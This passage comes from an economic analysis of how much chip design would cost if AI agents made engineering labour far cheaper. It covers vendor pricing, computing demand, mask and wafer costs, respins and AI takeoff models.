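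These results depend on the assumed team sizes. A start-up that spends $50 million to $75 million, including the same $28 million of non-labour costs, spends 44 to 63 per cent of its money on labour. If labour were ten times cheaper, the start-up's budget would fall to between $30 million and $33 million, so start-ups with quite different team sizes would spend almost the same. If the SoC's team were 50 per cent smaller or larger, and tool and IP spending changed with it, labour's share would be 49 or 69 per cent, and the remaining cost would be $230 million or $331 million.

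Industry-wide spending gives a rough check on labour's share. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that EDA software takes 9 to 12 per cent of the chip industry's research and development spending, or 12 to 15 per cent with the IP that EDA vendors sell. Labour therefore can't be much more than 85 per cent of the total, even before counting masks, wafers and servers. Tools and IP take 20 per cent of the start-up's budget and 9 per cent of the SoC's, which rises to 16 per cent with emulators. The industry average also includes companies' research on manufacturing processes, so a company that only designs chips should spend a larger share on tools.

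### Suppliers' labour could get cheaper too

Some of the remaining costs mostly pay for labour at other companies. A vendor can copy design software for almost nothing, so the price has to cover the wages of the programmers who wrote it and the staff who sell and support it, plus a profit. The same is true of IP that a vendor delivers as RTL. An analog interface is partly an exception, because its vendor usually has to make and measure test chips.

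Profits are a large part of what vendors charge. Synopsys and Cadence had operating margins of about 37 and 43 per cent in 2024, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Suppose a vendor keeps 40 per cent of the SoC company's $60 million as profit and spends the other $36 million on labour. If that labour also became ten times cheaper, the vendor could charge about $28 million and make the same profit in dollars, or $6 million and keep the same percentage margin. The SoC would then cost $248 million or $227 million, compared with $281 million if only the SoC company's own labour became cheaper.

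Design-software vendors may well keep the savings. The three largest have more than 85 per cent of the market, and customers renew at least 95 per cent of their contracts for core tools. Cadence has described a pricing tier for "virtual engineers", in which it would charge for AI agents as if they were additional staff. If it can charge nearly as much as an engineer costs, the chip company saves little, even if the agent costs little to run.

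If AI made design software cheap to write, new competitors could force prices down. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that no start-up can rebuild an EDA company's software from nothing, and their example is Mentor Graphics, the largest vendor in the late 1980s. Mentor tried to rewrite all its products at once, shipped them years late and full of bugs, and never regained its lead. But the rewrite failed because programming was expensive, so the example is weaker evidence if programming becomes cheap. Foundries are a more durable obstacle because they specify which programs customers must use for the final checks. A new vendor would need the foundries to test its software against real chips and approve it.

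Masks and wafers also include some labour, but the cost of machines and materials would remain even if that labour were free. Preparing the mask patterns takes a lot of computing, which can get cheaper. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that they had sped up specific mask calculations by a factor of 40 to 60. Faster calculations don't speed up writing a mask or printing a wafer, and no public price breakdown shows how much they could cut from the cost of a $40 million mask set.

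### Cheap labour uses more computing

The formula assumes that other costs stay the same as labour becomes cheaper, but agents also give a company reason to buy more computing. An engineer who can lay out a block in three ways might ask an agent to try three hundred. Frank Schirrmeister of Arteris told Semiconductor Engineering that AI makes it easy to explore more designs, and that each one needs more cloud computing. He expects computing to become a much larger part of the total cost.

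EDA vendors benefit from this because many now sell a pool of usage units instead of a licence for each engineer. They call these units tokens, but they are unrelated to the text tokens of language models. Kundojjala and colleagues report that AI features can multiply a project's token use by three to five. If the SoC company paid for all those tokens at the old price, its tool bill would rise from $45 million to between $135 million and $225 million. The increase would offset a quarter to a half of the $365 million it saved on labour.

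So far, companies' bills have risen much less. Synopsys says customers who renew with AI tools pay about 20 per cent more, which would add only $9 million. Customers typically use 60 to 70 per cent of the units they buy, so their unused units can cover some of the extra use, but not a threefold rise. They probably also get lower prices per unit or use the AI features for only part of the design.

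Computing capacity limits how many ideas a company can test. If agents produce $\lambda$ ideas a day, a share $q$ goes on to an expensive check, and each check occupies one server for $c$ days, then $m$ servers can keep up only if

$$\frac{\lambda q c}{m} < 1$$

This example slightly simplifies a condition in *Between Spark and Silicon*. Suppose agents propose 2,000 changes a day and each needs a three-hour layout run. The company would need at least 250 servers and 250 layout licences. At the $31,000 a month per licence assumed for the 7nm start-up, the licences would cost $7.75 million a month, the same as 310 engineers. If a quick check first rejected nine in ten ideas, 25 licences would be enough. Choosing what to test becomes more valuable as ideas become cheaper to produce, but a bad filter can reject the best design.

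Cheap labour does remove the cost of paying engineers while they wait. Olofsson estimated in 2016 that a team of 100 American engineers cost over $50,000 a day whether or not it got anything done, and he blamed much of the rise in design costs on large teams getting stuck. An AI agent uses no language-model tokens while it waits for a layout run, so its owner can stop paying for it during that time.

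### When computing becomes the largest cost

The SoC company spends $105 million on computing, including tool licences, emulators and servers, which is 16 per cent of the original budget. If labour were ten times cheaper, that share would rise to 37 per cent, even if the company ran no more simulations than before. Its computing spending would then have to rise by about two-thirds to exceed half of the total. The start-up's would have to nearly double.

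If agents do nearly all the work, most of the SoC's remaining $40.5 million labour cost may go to running language models. Counting that $40.5 million as computing brings computing to 52 per cent of the total, even without extra simulation. Computing would therefore become the largest cost once agents made labour about ten times cheaper, or sooner if they searched much more extensively than engineers do.

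At past growth rates, the change would be much slower. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, EDA spending has grown by 13 per cent a year and chip research and development by 7 per cent. At those rates, the share that goes to EDA and its vendors' IP would take 24 years to rise from 13.5 per cent to half. This projection assumes engineers stay as expensive as they are now, so it is a poor guide to a world with cheap agents. The growth rates do show, however, that the shift from people to tools began well before such agents existed.

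Marc Swinnen of Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that the cost of EDA tools is never a key consideration in chip economics, and that tools affect design cost mainly through engineers' productivity. That makes sense while engineers cost several times as much as their tools. If engineering labour were nearly free, tools would go from an eighth of the start-up's costs to a quarter.

### What thought alone can't supply

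A foundry has to measure how its new transistors behave before anyone can design with them reliably. Physics can predict much of that behaviour, but it also depends on small differences in film thickness or edge shape that come from the foundry's own machines. A finished process design kit (PDK) therefore depends on data from test wafers as well as on simulations.

Engineers learn things from first silicon that the models left out. An agent may find the cause of a fault in minutes, but if the correction needs new wafers, the company has to wait for them. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2021 industry estimate that fabrication on an advanced process takes about 14 to 20 weeks. Engineers then still have to run the chip at different voltages and temperatures and test how it ages, although better software can choose the most useful measurements.

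Chip companies also lack information about the workloads their customers will run. A company can ask for recordings of what customers run today and test the design with them in emulation, but those recordings won't include the AI models that customers invent during the two years before the chip goes on sale. Cheap labour may help by shortening the design time, so that the company doesn't have to predict as far ahead.

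The exact rules and transistor models in a foundry's PDK are confidential, and agents can't work them out by reasoning. But the information already exists, so a company can get it by signing a contract or hiring a design partner. It can then let its agents use the information if the contract allows.

### How better models and proofs could save masks

The argument against treating the physical cost as fixed is that companies pay for some trials only because they didn't think hard enough beforehand. A respin is the clearest example. If better verification avoided the SoC's respin, its cost with cheap labour would fall from $281 million to $221 million, or 34 per cent of the original cost. This $60 million saving is larger than the saving from making the remaining labour free.

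Cheap labour also makes it worth checking much more. If half of the SoC's hardware effort goes into verification, that work costs about $113 million today. Doing twice as much would cost another $113 million, almost double the price of the respin it was meant to prevent. At a tenth of the price, the extra work costs $11 million and pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a respin by 19 percentage points. (This leaves out the extra computing, but also the value of avoiding a delay.)

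Proofs could be especially useful, because engineers now limit them partly to save their own time. Agents could write many more properties, divide a large block into smaller ones and prove that the pieces work together. But *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that proving two circuits compute the same values does not show that the new one meets its timing or power limits. Proofs could therefore prevent many respins caused by logic errors, but fewer of those caused by the silicon's electrical behaviour.

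Models trained on measurements can reduce the number of further measurements needed. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes a study at the chipmaker NXP of chips that each went through 41 to 164 production tests. For some of these chips, the study proposed dropping 42 to 74 per cent of the tests. The saving in time could be smaller, since tests vary in length, and it would reduce the cost of each unit rather than the design cost. The method also needs test results from chips already manufactured.

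I would expect respins to become rarer before any other physical cost falls much. A company would still need one mask set and some wafers to make a chip, and those cost $42 million for the SoC.

### What takeoff researchers assume

Researchers who study AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some human work to automating nearly all of it, usually model hardware research as a whole and rarely estimate chip design separately.

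The best-known model is the one Tom Davidson developed for a report published by Open Philanthropy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model calculates progress in hardware from capital, labour, computing and the level of automation. Its median estimate is 3.6 years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive work in the economy and AI that could automate all of it. If chip design were automated at the same rate as the economy as a whole and automated work were free, the SoC would cost 87 per cent of its original budget at the start of that period and 37 per cent at the end. Applying the economy-wide rate to chip design is an assumption made here and is not part of Davidson's model.

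*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions chip design only as an earlier feedback loop, in which better chips run better tools for designing chips. For AI research, it estimates that at full automation even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce 100 times larger. If chip companies got 100 times as much labour for their money, the SoC would still cost 38 per cent of the original and the start-up's chip 44 per cent. The feedback loop would therefore lower the cost of a design much less than the growth of the workforce suggests.

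Li predicts that autonomous chip design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people in the loop. Even if labour costs fell by the same factor, that saving alone would not bring either budget below 37 per cent of the original.

*Between Spark and Silicon* gives more cautious numbers, in three scenarios for a project that runs from specification to a tested and qualified chip. In the most optimistic, writing the RTL becomes eight times as fast and verification four times as fast, but the whole project still takes half as long as before. The middle scenario saves 32 per cent of the time and the conservative one 14 per cent. The inputs are invented to show how the stages combine, so the results aren't forecasts. They also measure time rather than cost, and fabrication matters more to the schedule than to the budgets.

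These estimates differ partly in how easily they assume one input can replace another. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two correspond roughly to $L$ and $s$. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the third for AI research with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, between labour and computing. Researchers can replace experiments with thought if $\sigma$ is high, but need both in nearly fixed proportions if it is close to zero.

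Applying the same equation to chip design, with everything except labour as the other input, gives a remaining cost of

$$R = \left[(1-L) + L\,s^{\sigma-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

When $\sigma$ is zero, this is the formula from the beginning of the section. As $\sigma$ approaches one, the remaining cost becomes $s^{-L}$, which has no lower limit. The table shows what the SoC would cost, in millions of dollars.

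| Elasticity | Labour 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 281 | 244 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 210 | 122 | 89 |
| 1 | 152 | 36 | 0 |

Very cheap labour can't bring the cost down to the bottom row's $36 million, because that wouldn't buy the mask set. The middle row's $122 million is possible. One mask set, the trial wafers, the packages and the boards cost $60 million, which leaves $62 million for labour, tools, IP and computing. To stay within that, the company would have to avoid the respin and replace many simulations with better reasoning, and its suppliers would probably have to cut their prices. But companies that adopt AI tools currently run more simulations, though many of them want a better chip rather than a cheaper design.

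The effect on the price of finished chips depends on volume. The $365 million that the SoC company saves on labour is about $36 per chip over ten million units, but $3,650 per chip over 100,000. Cheap labour would therefore matter most for specialised chips that few customers need. *Chiplet Cloud* estimated in 2023 that running ChatGPT on graphics processors cost $255 million a year, so a custom chip with a $35 million design cost would have to be only 1.14 times as cost-effective to pay for itself. A service that costs $40 million a year to run could not recover the start-up's $64 million design cost within a year. If nearly free labour reduced the design cost to $31.6 million, the service could recover it in that time with a chip that cut its running costs by about 80 per cent.
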